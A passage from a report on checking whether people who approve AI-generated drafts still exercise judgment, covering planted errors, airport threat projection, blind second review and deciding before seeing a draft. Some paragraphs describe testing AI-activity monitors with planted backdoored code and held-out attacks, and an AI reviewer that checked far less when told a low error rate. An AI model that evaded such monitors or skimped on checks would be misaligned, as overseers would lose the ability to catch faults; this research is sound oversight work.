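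*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some evidence of how much opening the source matters, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked briefs containing planted wrong figures and could look up the source lines. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, while none of the 16 reviews that let the error through had looked at such a line.

How much the model checked depended on the error rate the researchers gave it for the drafter. When they said 3 percent of briefs were wrong, although the true share was 30 percent, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave it the true figure, it looked something up in every review. If people react similarly, an agency that announces how accurate its new software is should check whether its reviewers then open fewer files.

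Opening a document probably predicts catching an error less reliably for people, who can open a document without taking it in. They can also put effort into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI system as it wrote code. They were confident, and might have looked diligent in an activity log, but they missed defects that caused no visible failure because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

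### Written reasons

A reviewer can also write down why they approved a draft. The ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers considered in reaching their final decision. The note's value depends on whether it contains anything the reviewer couldn't have taken from the draft.

Specific details in a reviewer's reasons can show that the reviewer checked the file. "I have considered the file and agree" would fit any case, like the formulae that the Australian judges criticised. But if a referee writes, "She says she posted the form on 1 March, but the envelope in exhibit 6 has a postmark of 9 March," and the draft never mentions the envelope, the referee must have found it in the file. A calculation redone from the original figures is similar evidence. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, calls for both quoted evidence and quantities recomputed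 from the inputs.

An auditor could take fifty approvals and count how many of the reviewers' notes contain a fact, objection or calculation missing from the draft. One empty note means little, because a careful reviewer of a complete draft may have nothing to add. But if a reviewer has approved several hundred drafts and never added anything, it is hard to believe they read the files. The count is still indirect evidence of judgment, since a reviewer may cite one exhibit and miss the problem in another.

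### Planted errors

An organisation can directly test whether a reviewer would approve a materially wrong draft by giving them one. *Known Good, Known Bad* describes a procedure that also works for this test. Someone first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified reference version. They then introduce one known change and record how long the reviewer took and what material the reviewer had.

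The test should make only one change to the draft, because if a reviewer rejects a draft with three errors, nobody knows which ones they noticed. The reviewer should also have to say what is wrong, because a suspicious reviewer might reject a planted draft for a bad reason. The error must be material and visible in the file, as in the working test.

Planted errors that are easy to invent tend to be too easy for reviewers to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the benchmark was useless once AI models tried it. Making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader had to notice something was missing. The same applies to drafts of legal decisions. A wrong date is easy to plant, but Nevada's software also missed documents in testing, so some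 planted drafts should overlook documents too. The best source of errors may be the AI system's own past mistakes, since they are realistic by definition.

The planted draft must arrive in the ordinary queue, in the usual format, with nothing in its file name or history that identifies it as a test. Reviewers may know that the organisation runs such tests, as airport screeners do, so long as they can't tell which drafts are planted. The organisation must also stop an approved fake from taking effect. It can use a copy of a closed case with an invented claimant, and have the software intercept the approval before it produces a letter or a payment.

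Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth request, part of that drop comes from a change in the mix of testers rather than from fatigue.

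Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company published the result to explain why it was making that checker the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work might do better. But even if they caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful, with the organisation providing "deliberately misleading information" if the human disagrees with the AI. Read literally, this would test whether someone can talk a reviewer out of a sound objection, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't test whether the reviewer notices errors in the first place. The ICO lists the exercise as an option to consider, not as a way to meet its expectations, and doesn't specify how many tests to run or what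 score is good enough.

Rules are stricter for American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite this precedent in proposing that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the work of their AI agents. The companies' automated monitors scan that work and refer a small part of it to people. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested such monitors by planting failures, but they write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors refer.

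### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. That is a catch rate of 60 percent, but luck has a large effect on so short a test. If p is the catch rate and n is the number of planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. A more exact calculation gives a range from 36 to 81 percent, so the reviewer may miss most errors or catch four in five. Catching 36 of 60 would give the same catch rate but a narrower range, from 47 to 72 percent. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of planted errors, halving it takes four times as many. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could have a true catch rate of about 83 percent.

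A reviewer who handles 20 drafts a day, one in fifty of them containing a planted error, would need 150 working days to see sixty planted errors. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week. Even if one in ten of those records were planted, the team as a whole would need twelve weeks to see sixty.

An agency can estimate how well an office catches errors much sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. The pooled estimate is enough to decide whether to rely on the office's review. But an office that catches 60 percent of errors might have one reviewer who finds nearly all of them and another who finds almost none, and the pooled figure would not identify either reviewer. The agency also needs separate samples to learn whether reviewers are worse at spotting omissions than legal mistakes.

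### What airports have learned

Airports test security screeners every day by planting fictional threats in X-ray images of bags, a method called threat image projection. As screeners work, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was fictional and, if so, examines the bag again without it. The system also notifies screeners when they miss a fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). Britain has an officially approved set of fictional threats, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

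Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threat images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual.

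On average, a screener had to see 125 fictional threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. About 100 were enough for 0.7 as long as the images were hard enough. A standard formula predicted these numbers well. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

If a score based on 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, one based on 200 has a reliability of 1.4 divided by 1.7, or about 0.82. The average screener saw 345 images in six months. The reviewer with 20 drafts a day would see about 50 test drafts in that time, far too few to justify disciplining them over a score.

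The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats also did better on the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the fictional-threat score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners found only 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for fictional threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90 percent of fictional threats should not be expected to find 90 percent of real ones. They also cite an earlier study that found a moderate link between the two scores in one set of data and none in another.

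Planted errors are therefore better for comparing people, or the same people over time, than for estimating how many real errors get through. Even comparisons over time can mislead. The airport's average score rose over the four years until so many screeners scored near the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish between them. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. The two collections held about 1,000 images each, and an average screener saw nearly 700 a year, so repeats were common. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 percent.

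Planted test items can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats, and 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic in some way. In some, an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Screeners might learn to look for such oddities instead of weapons. A legal error that a person typed into smooth AI prose can stand out in the same way.

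The airport's data also didn't show how often each screener raised a false alarm, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. An office can avoid this gap by planting verified good drafts alongside the bad ones and counting how many of each the reviewer rejects. Without that count, the test can't show whether a reviewer is spoiling good drafts, as Reviewer B did.

### When real errors are rare

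People are less likely to find something when it seldom appears, even if they would recognise it. Psychologists call this the target prevalence effect. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a shift in how people respond, so that a screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags becomes less inclined to report a threat. Airports plant fictional threats partly to counter this effect by making threats appear more often.

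That creates a conflict between testing reviewers and training them. Suppose an AI system makes one material error in 1,000 drafts and the agency plants 29 more, so that reviewers face thirty times as many errors as before. They may become more alert, but their score then reflects only how they work while the planting continues. If the agency stops, it can't assume that they will go on catching the same share. An agency that plants errors as training should keep doing it. One that wants to know how reviewers behave under ordinary conditions should plant errors sparingly and wait longer for a result.

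There are reasons to expect some training effect. Reviewers in most offices rarely learn that they have missed something, whereas airport screeners find out immediately. The EDPS recommends threat image projection as a model for keeping people engaged when they oversee automated decisions, and cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. The rising scores at the European airport could also reflect training, but every screener saw the fictional threats, so there was no comparison group.

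The feedback can also give reviewers false reassurance. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional threat. A reviewer might similarly notice something odd in a draft, learn that it isn't a test, and stop worrying. Airports help to prevent this by running covert tests with real objects. In an office, the closest equivalent is to tell reviewers about the genuine errors that came through their queue, including those a colleague caught.

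### Blind parallel review

Planted errors test reviewers only against mistakes that someone thought of. To find the others, an agency can take a random sample of real cases and give each file to a second reviewer, who decides the case without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. A third person then examines any disagreement. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement for live decisions, in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's view. It says this reduces the influence of the first judgment on the second, though it cites no trial that measured the benefit.

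The third person is needed because the second reviewer may be the one who is wrong. In cases that call for discretion, both answers may be acceptable, and counting every difference as an error would make the first reviewer look careless. The second reviewer and the third person should be independent of the people they check, unlike the Louisiana judges who reconsidered their colleagues' denials.

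Suppose the agency rechecks 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example. It would expect to find about 4 wrong decisions by Reviewer A and about 17 by Reviewer B. Those results would put A's true error rate between 0.5 and 5 percent and B's between 5 and 13 percent, so 200 cases are just about enough to tell the two apart. The agency would find spoiled drafts as well as missed errors, because the second reviewer also looks at overridden drafts.

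The same 200 cases give a much less precise estimate of A's catch rate, because they would contain only about 10 wrong drafts. If A had caught 7 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. If the AI made only one error in 1,000 drafts, there would be an 82 percent chance that the sample contained no wrong drafts. Every decision in it might then be correct even if the first reviewer had read nothing, so an agency with good software still needs planted errors.

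An organisation can also use parallel review to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer caught 35 wrong drafts in a large sample, the second reviewer's decisions exposed 40, and 28 of these were the same. The second reviewer's decisions therefore exposed 80 percent of the errors the first had caught. If they also exposed 80 percent of all errors, the total is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50. Together the reviewers found 47, which leaves about 3 that neither noticed. The true number is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for another, and this method can't detect errors caused by a misunderstanding that the whole office shares.

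A long series of clean audits may show that review is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* suggests requiring roughly 3/q audits in a row without an error, where q is the highest error rate at which the organisation could safely skip review. For an acceptable rate of 1 in 100, that means about 300 clean audits, and for 1 in 1,000, about 3,000. In the paper's experiment, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which rules out an error rate much above 2 percent but not one of 1 percent. The count should start again when the supplier changes the model.

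Sampling gives the people concerned only limited protection. The EDPS points out that the check comes after the decision has taken effect and does not help anyone whose case is outside the sample. A small random sample may also include few people from a group that the AI treats badly. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An agency that does this should keep the extra cases separate from the random sample, or correct for them, because otherwise they will distort its estimate of the overall error rate.

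### How people can game the tests

| Measure | How someone could game it | How it could distort honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Change a few drafts at random to reach the expected share | Reviewers alter good drafts, or avoid overrides that managers dislike |
| Time and access logs | Open every document and do something else | Reviewers linger over easy files and have less time for hard ones |
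| Written reasons | Ask an AI system to find a detail in the file and write the note | Reviewers spend their time on notes that nobody needs |
| Planted errors | Warn colleagues, or learn what the fakes look like | Reviewers look for the planted kinds of error and reject too much |
| Blind parallel review | Look up the first decision, or ask the same AI system | Second reviewers copy the office's habits to avoid disagreements |

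AI makes written reasons easy to fake. Until recently, a note that cited the postmark in exhibit 6 was good evidence that a person had looked at the exhibit. Now an AI system with access to the file can write that note. Access logs help a little because they show whether the reviewer opened the exhibit, but a reviewer who knows about the logs can open the exhibit for a few seconds without reading it.

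Planted errors are harder to game because reviewers can't predict what they have to find. But reviewers may work differently if they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. An organisation can check for this by comparing the catch rate on planted errors with the rate on genuine errors that parallel review uncovers, much as the airport did with its projected threats and covert tests.

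The stakes affect how much people cheat. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn to recognise the test images. If a few planted errors a month decided an office worker's bonus, the result would depend largely on luck, and colleagues would have reason to warn one another. It is safer to use early results to change the workload or the way the software presents its drafts, and to act against individuals only after a long record of misses.

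Managers can game the tests too. A company trying to assure a regulator that its human review works can plant obvious errors and report that its reviewers caught 98 percent, without mentioning how easy the errors were to spot. One safeguard is to have an outsider write the errors and keep some of them secret from the company. Apollo Research did this when it tested Anthropic's automated checker. After Anthropic improved the checker using one set of attacks, Apollo tested it again on another set that the company had never seen, and the checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. A regulator could ask for the same arrangement for human reviewers, and ask to see the planted errors along with the score.

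## Does it help to make reviewers decide before they see the draft?

A manager can use planted errors and audits to detect when reviewers have stopped exercising judgment, but then has to change how the reviewers work. One simple change is a procedure called own view first, in which the reviewer studies the file and records a conclusion before seeing the draft.

Deciding first may help because a draft not only proposes an answer but also selects which facts to mention and which questions to ask. Suppose a Nevada draft rejects an appeal because the claimant filed late. A referee who starts with the draft will probably check the dates, find them correct and sign. A referee who starts with the file might write, "Late, but the notice went to an old address." If the draft then leaves out the address, she will notice because she can compare it with her own note.

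Recording the reviewer's first decision also helps the organisation tell good reliance on AI from bad, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains. If the reviewer was right and the AI was wrong, the record shows whether the reviewer kept the correct answer or gave it up. If the AI was right, it shows whether the reviewer accepted the correction or kept the mistake. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI, and the same is true of every approved case that has no recorded first decision.

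### Judges, fingerprints and mammograms

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, works this way in most cases. Shi (2005) described the procedure in *The internal working practice of the International Court of Justice* while he was the court's president. After the hearings, the president gives the judges a list of questions that the court will probably have to decide. Each judge then spends up to several weeks writing a Note, which sets out a preliminary view of the whole case and can exceed a hundred pages. Staff translate the Notes and hand them all out at the same time. The judges deliberate only after reading them, and then a committee drawn from the majority drafts the judgment.

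Shi called the writing an essential part of deliberation because it makes each judge analyse and reorganise a mass of material, which is close to Posner's argument against judges who only edit. The Notes aren't fully independent, because judges may discuss specific issues informally while they write and they see the president's list first, though they can propose additions. The court also sometimes skips the Notes in incidental proceedings to save time. It amended the resolution on its internal practice in 2023, according to the International Court of Justice's *Amendments to the Rules of Court* (2023). Nobody seems to have measured whether the Notes improve the court's judgments, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the deliberations are secret and there is no similar court without Notes to compare.

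Forensic laboratories have a narrower version called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. An examiner who looks at a suspect's fingerprint first may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's move in this direction to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom it wrongly connected to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning. The case shows why the order might matter, but there appears to be no figure for how many errors the new order prevents.

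The best measurements come from breast cancer screening, where many European programmes have two people read each mammogram. In England, some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second and others show it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements across 1,119,191 women. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. So in about five of every hundred such cases, the second reader apparently agreed because they had seen the first reader's decision. Those cases could then skip the further discussion that a disagreement triggers.

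The effect on patients was less clear. Centres recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader worked blind (3.96 against 4.16 percent), and the difference in cancers found was small enough that it could be chance. Blinding can't explain all of the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women in the blind group, and they had no earlier decision to see. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blind double reading found 83 percent of cancers and open double reading found 76 percent, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. That programme had no third opinion to settle disagreements.

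*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* instead measures the effect of adding a second independent reader. In 99,013 screenings, the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. That is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

### What happens when researchers change the order

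Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran a well-known early test with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked people to find the ingredient in a pictured meal that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI was right three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, ask for the suggestion, or wait for it.

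When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately answered 8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 27 percent under the forcing designs and 49 percent among people with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the study gives no reason to prefer asking people for their own view first over delaying the suggestion. Forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the questions (57 against 56 percent), which implies that it lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice in this experiment.

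Newer experiments use chatbots, and their results differ. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and another famous brain teaser. People who answered before they could consult ChatGPT did much better than people who had it from the start. But ChatGPT always gave the right answer, and those who answered first consulted it about twice as often. Trying the puzzle may simply have shown them that they needed help. If ChatGPT had been wrong, consulting it more could have hurt them. Answering first would lose this advantage in an office where reviewers always see the draft.

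Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors diagnose written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other submitted its own answers first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so a procedure that made doctors rely on it more would tend to raise their scores.

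*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used the task most like reviewing a case file. The 393 participants received a set of documents about contamination in a town, some of which were irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, and others only in the last third of their time. The researchers scored the essays mainly on the number of valid arguments.

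| Task | Own view first | AI from the start | No AI | Quality of the AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Two puzzles | 66.7% | 48.8% | 33.0% | Always right |
| Medical diagnosis | 82% | 85% | 75% | As good as the assisted doctors, or better |
| Essay in 30 minutes | 5.77 | 4.71 | 5.76 | No misreported documents found in testing |
| Essay in 10 minutes | 1.86 | 3.49 | 2.75 | The same |

With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays, although the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. With 10 minutes, they wrote worse essays, and this difference was significant. Those who got the chatbot partway through did worse even than people who never got it, perhaps because switching took time they didn't have. The reversal itself is well supported, so asking reviewers to form their own view first can backfire in an office that is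 already short of time.

People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents after 30 minutes than people who had none. A reviewer who can't remember the documents would find it hard to notice what a draft leaves out.

None of these three newer experiments set out to test whether the procedure helps reviewers catch a wrong draft, which is its main purpose. The evidence on that is thinner and mixed. The 2021 study found a gain, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. Some of the benefit may come from the extra time alone. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people with 10.

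A recorded view also doesn't stop the AI from pulling the reviewer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. The results fit this formula:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

An expert who had estimated 20 percent and then saw the AI's figure of 40 would typically settle on a little under 30. Experts moved toward the AI's figure whether doing so would make their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time pressure. Splitting the difference is sensible if both estimates are about equally good, but a reviewer who must grant or reject an appeal has no middle option.

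### Keeping the first view from the AI

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who went first had to paste their answers into the AI system, which was then supposed to analyze the case independently. In 48 percent of a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, that happened in 3 percent.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this problem in 61 published medical cases and 21 model configurations. They told each model to do its own analysis, but showed it a doctor's reasoning first. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists of diagnoses became 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed.

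An AI that repeats the reviewer's mistake gives the reviewer false confirmation, which is worse than no second opinion. The software should therefore finish its draft without access to the reviewer's view. In a system like Nevada's, this only requires keeping the referee's note out of the file that the software reads.

### What the procedure costs

Reviewers take longer when they have to form their own view before seeing the draft, though perhaps not by much. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who decided first spent 57 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded participants who had broken the rules, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a referee with forty drafts would need about another hour. The extra time could be much longer for her, because the doctors read a short written case, while she may have to read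 exhibits she would otherwise have skipped, although reading them is part of the job the agency pays her to do.

Deciding first can also make people cling to a poor answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their own first judgment, although clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Giving the AI too little weight does more harm the better the AI is compared with the reviewer.

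However, seeing the AI's output late can lead people to reconsider a view they have already formed. In the 30-minute essays, people who worked entirely alone argued more one-sidedly than people who got the chatbot near the end, even though both groups made about the same number of arguments. After seeing the AI's analysis, the doctors who had gone first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

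Perhaps the most serious problem in practice is that reviewers may give only a token first opinion. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not fully follow the procedure, and some of them pasted in the case without any answer of their own. They were volunteers in a trial that lasted about an hour, so reviewers with a daily quota would probably do this more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that work best against overreliance are often the most frustrating to use, which gives people a reason to avoid following them.

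If an agency rejects 80 percent of appeals, a reviewer who types "reject" as a first view every time will match most final decisions. A manager can look for this by checking whether the reviewer's first views ever differ from the usual outcome, and whether they are right more often than a fixed guess would be. It also helps to require reviewers to give the fact that decided the matter as well as the result. Neither measure will stop a reviewer from asking another AI system for a first view.

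### When the reviewer can't form a view

Some AI output, such as a large program, is too long for anyone to work through independently. Other output is too difficult for the reviewer even with extra time. A view formed before seeing the draft is then a guess, and comparing the draft with it reveals little.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging answers to questions outside their expertise. In one experiment, 192 people gave the probability of each possible answer before and after a conversation with GPT-4, which was right on 75 percent of the questions. Reading arguments for both answers before the conversation helped when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In another, people who read the model's long answers and then researched them online became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues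 also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the participants had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. If that is right, deciding first will help less as models surpass their reviewers' knowledge.

Reviewers can still do part of the work first, and the easiest part is listing the decisive questions. A 1997 rule of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea lets each judge write a brief note before the hearing, naming the main issues and any points to clarify. A reviewer could do the same in a few minutes and then check whether the draft answers each question. This should reveal issues the draft ignores, but not issues it gets wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this method with AI drafts.

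A reviewer can also read some of the source material before the AI's summary of it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and an AI summary in different orders. The summary had more influence when people saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. The study was about shopping, which is very different from deciding an appeal, but changing the reading order adds no work.

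In long projects, people can make the important choices before they see the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes AI-assisted social science in which a researcher approves key decisions before any estimates are visible, so that a welcome result can't influence the choice of method. The paper did not measure how carefully the researchers made those decisions. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), having people decide a task's intermediate steps themselves reduced overreliance on the AI but led them to reject too much good advice.

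Finally, an agency can have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without a draft. A referee with forty cases might decide two of them that way. This keeps her in practice, but it doesn't directly help the other 38 claimants. If she sees the AI's draft only after she has finished, the sample also serves as a small blind parallel review.

### Where it is worth doing

The procedure suits cases that a competent person can decide alone in minutes, provided they have that time and the AI still makes mistakes they would notice. Reading a mammogram is the clearest example, and deciding a case from a short file is a reasonable extension. The procedure suits appeals hearings particularly well, because a referee who has just heard the evidence has mostly formed a view and would need only a minute or two to write down the outcome and the main reason before seeing the draft. However, the experiments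 tested recommendations, chatbots and summaries, not complete draft rulings, which take more work to reject.

Where reviewers are badly short of time or the AI is much better than they are, the evidence does not support making them decide before they see its draft. The method is also a poor fit for long streams of small approvals, such as the permission requests a programmer receives, because most of them don't need careful thought and people would soon enter anything to get past the screen.

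An agency that adopts the procedure should also decide what happens when the reviewer's first view and the draft disagree. In English breast screening, a third reader or a group settles disagreements. If the reviewer just chooses again, she does so with the draft in front of her, and the AI can influence her as it did the pathologists. Where a mistake would be serious, it would be safer to lock the first view and send disagreements to someone else.

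## Which checks on reviewers have kept them judging?

Organisations use several safeguards to keep people who sign drafts judging them, including sending disagreements to a second person, audits, extra signatures, lighter caseloads, appeals and warnings to stay alert. Most of these are older than AI, and they usually appeal because they sound sensible. There is better evidence for judging an audit programme at an American tribunal, because the way the tribunal picked cases created an experiment.

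### Auditing a sample of drafts

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for American veterans, mostly about disability payments. Staff lawyers write the decisions and judges sign them. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), some 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year, or more than two per judge every working day. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which some of its most talented lawyers read randomly selected drafts. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

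A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to a specialised federal court, which may reverse the decision or send it back to be redone. If the extra check removed errors, the checked decisions should have been appealed, reversed or sent back less often. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested this in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The Board had randomly selected between 5 and 10 percent of drafts for review, so the checked and unchecked drafts should otherwise have been alike. The check had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and the estimates were precise, so too little data is unlikely to explain the result.

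The comparison can't show whether the programme deterred mistakes. Any draft might be picked for review, so the prospect of a check could have made judges more careful with all of them, improving both groups equally. Even if it did, many mistakes remained. When the review team found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time.

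Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". The Board used the reviews to calculate the accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent that it reported to Congress. Every error the team recorded lowered that rate, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. David Ames, who had run the quality review office, writes with Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme served to mollify Congress "with the appearance of accuracy".

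The audit still worked in much the same way in 2023. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that reviewers look only for errors the Board considers "undebatable". A reviewer who suspects one adds it to the agenda for a team meeting. Most of the team, and its chief, must agree before anyone tells the judge, who may then follow the advice, dispute it or do nothing. The team checks about 300 drafts a month, under 4 percent of the total. This sample is large enough to estimate the yearly accuracy rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but the audit does not correct errors in the other 96 percent of drafts.

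Even if judges had obeyed every memorandum, such a narrow check could have prevented few returns from the court. Suppose the team finds errors in 6 percent of drafts, as an accuracy rate of 94 percent implies. Suppose also that veterans appeal 8 percent of decisions and the court sends back 78 percent of those. A Board official gave roughly these shares in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024). Out of 1,000 checked drafts, about 62 would come back from the court. The team would have flagged 60 drafts, but if veterans appealed those no more often than the rest, only about 5 would have reached the court. Correcting all 60 would therefore prevent at most about 5 of the 62 returns.

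The Board disputes that its returned cases show poor decisions. Kenneth Arnold, its vice chairman, told the committee that most returns are settlements between lawyers that no judge of the court has looked at, and that few of the veterans end up with more money. When the court's judges do rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen. These are good reasons not to treat every returned case as a wrong result. But GAO notes that in these settlements the department's lawyers agree that the Board made a factual or legal error. Often the error is an inadequate explanation, which a Board judge could have noticed just by reading the draft critically.

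The experiment therefore counts against audits that use a lenient standard and leave corrections optional, but it doesn't show that a stricter audit would fail. Ho and two co-authors suggest in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that software could extend checks from a small sample to every draft. They describe a tool at the Social Security Administration that flags more than 30 types of possible error before a decision goes out. But a judge could ignore the tool's flags as easily as a memorandum, or come to assume that an unflagged draft is sound.

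### Comparing notes with a colleague

Ho (2017) had better results with food safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately, and then discussed where they differed.

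Pairs of health inspectors who had seen the same kitchen disagreed in about 60 percent of inspections. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. Managers used these disagreements to find the parts of the health code that caused the most confusion, and they wrote guidance and ran weekly training sessions on those parts.

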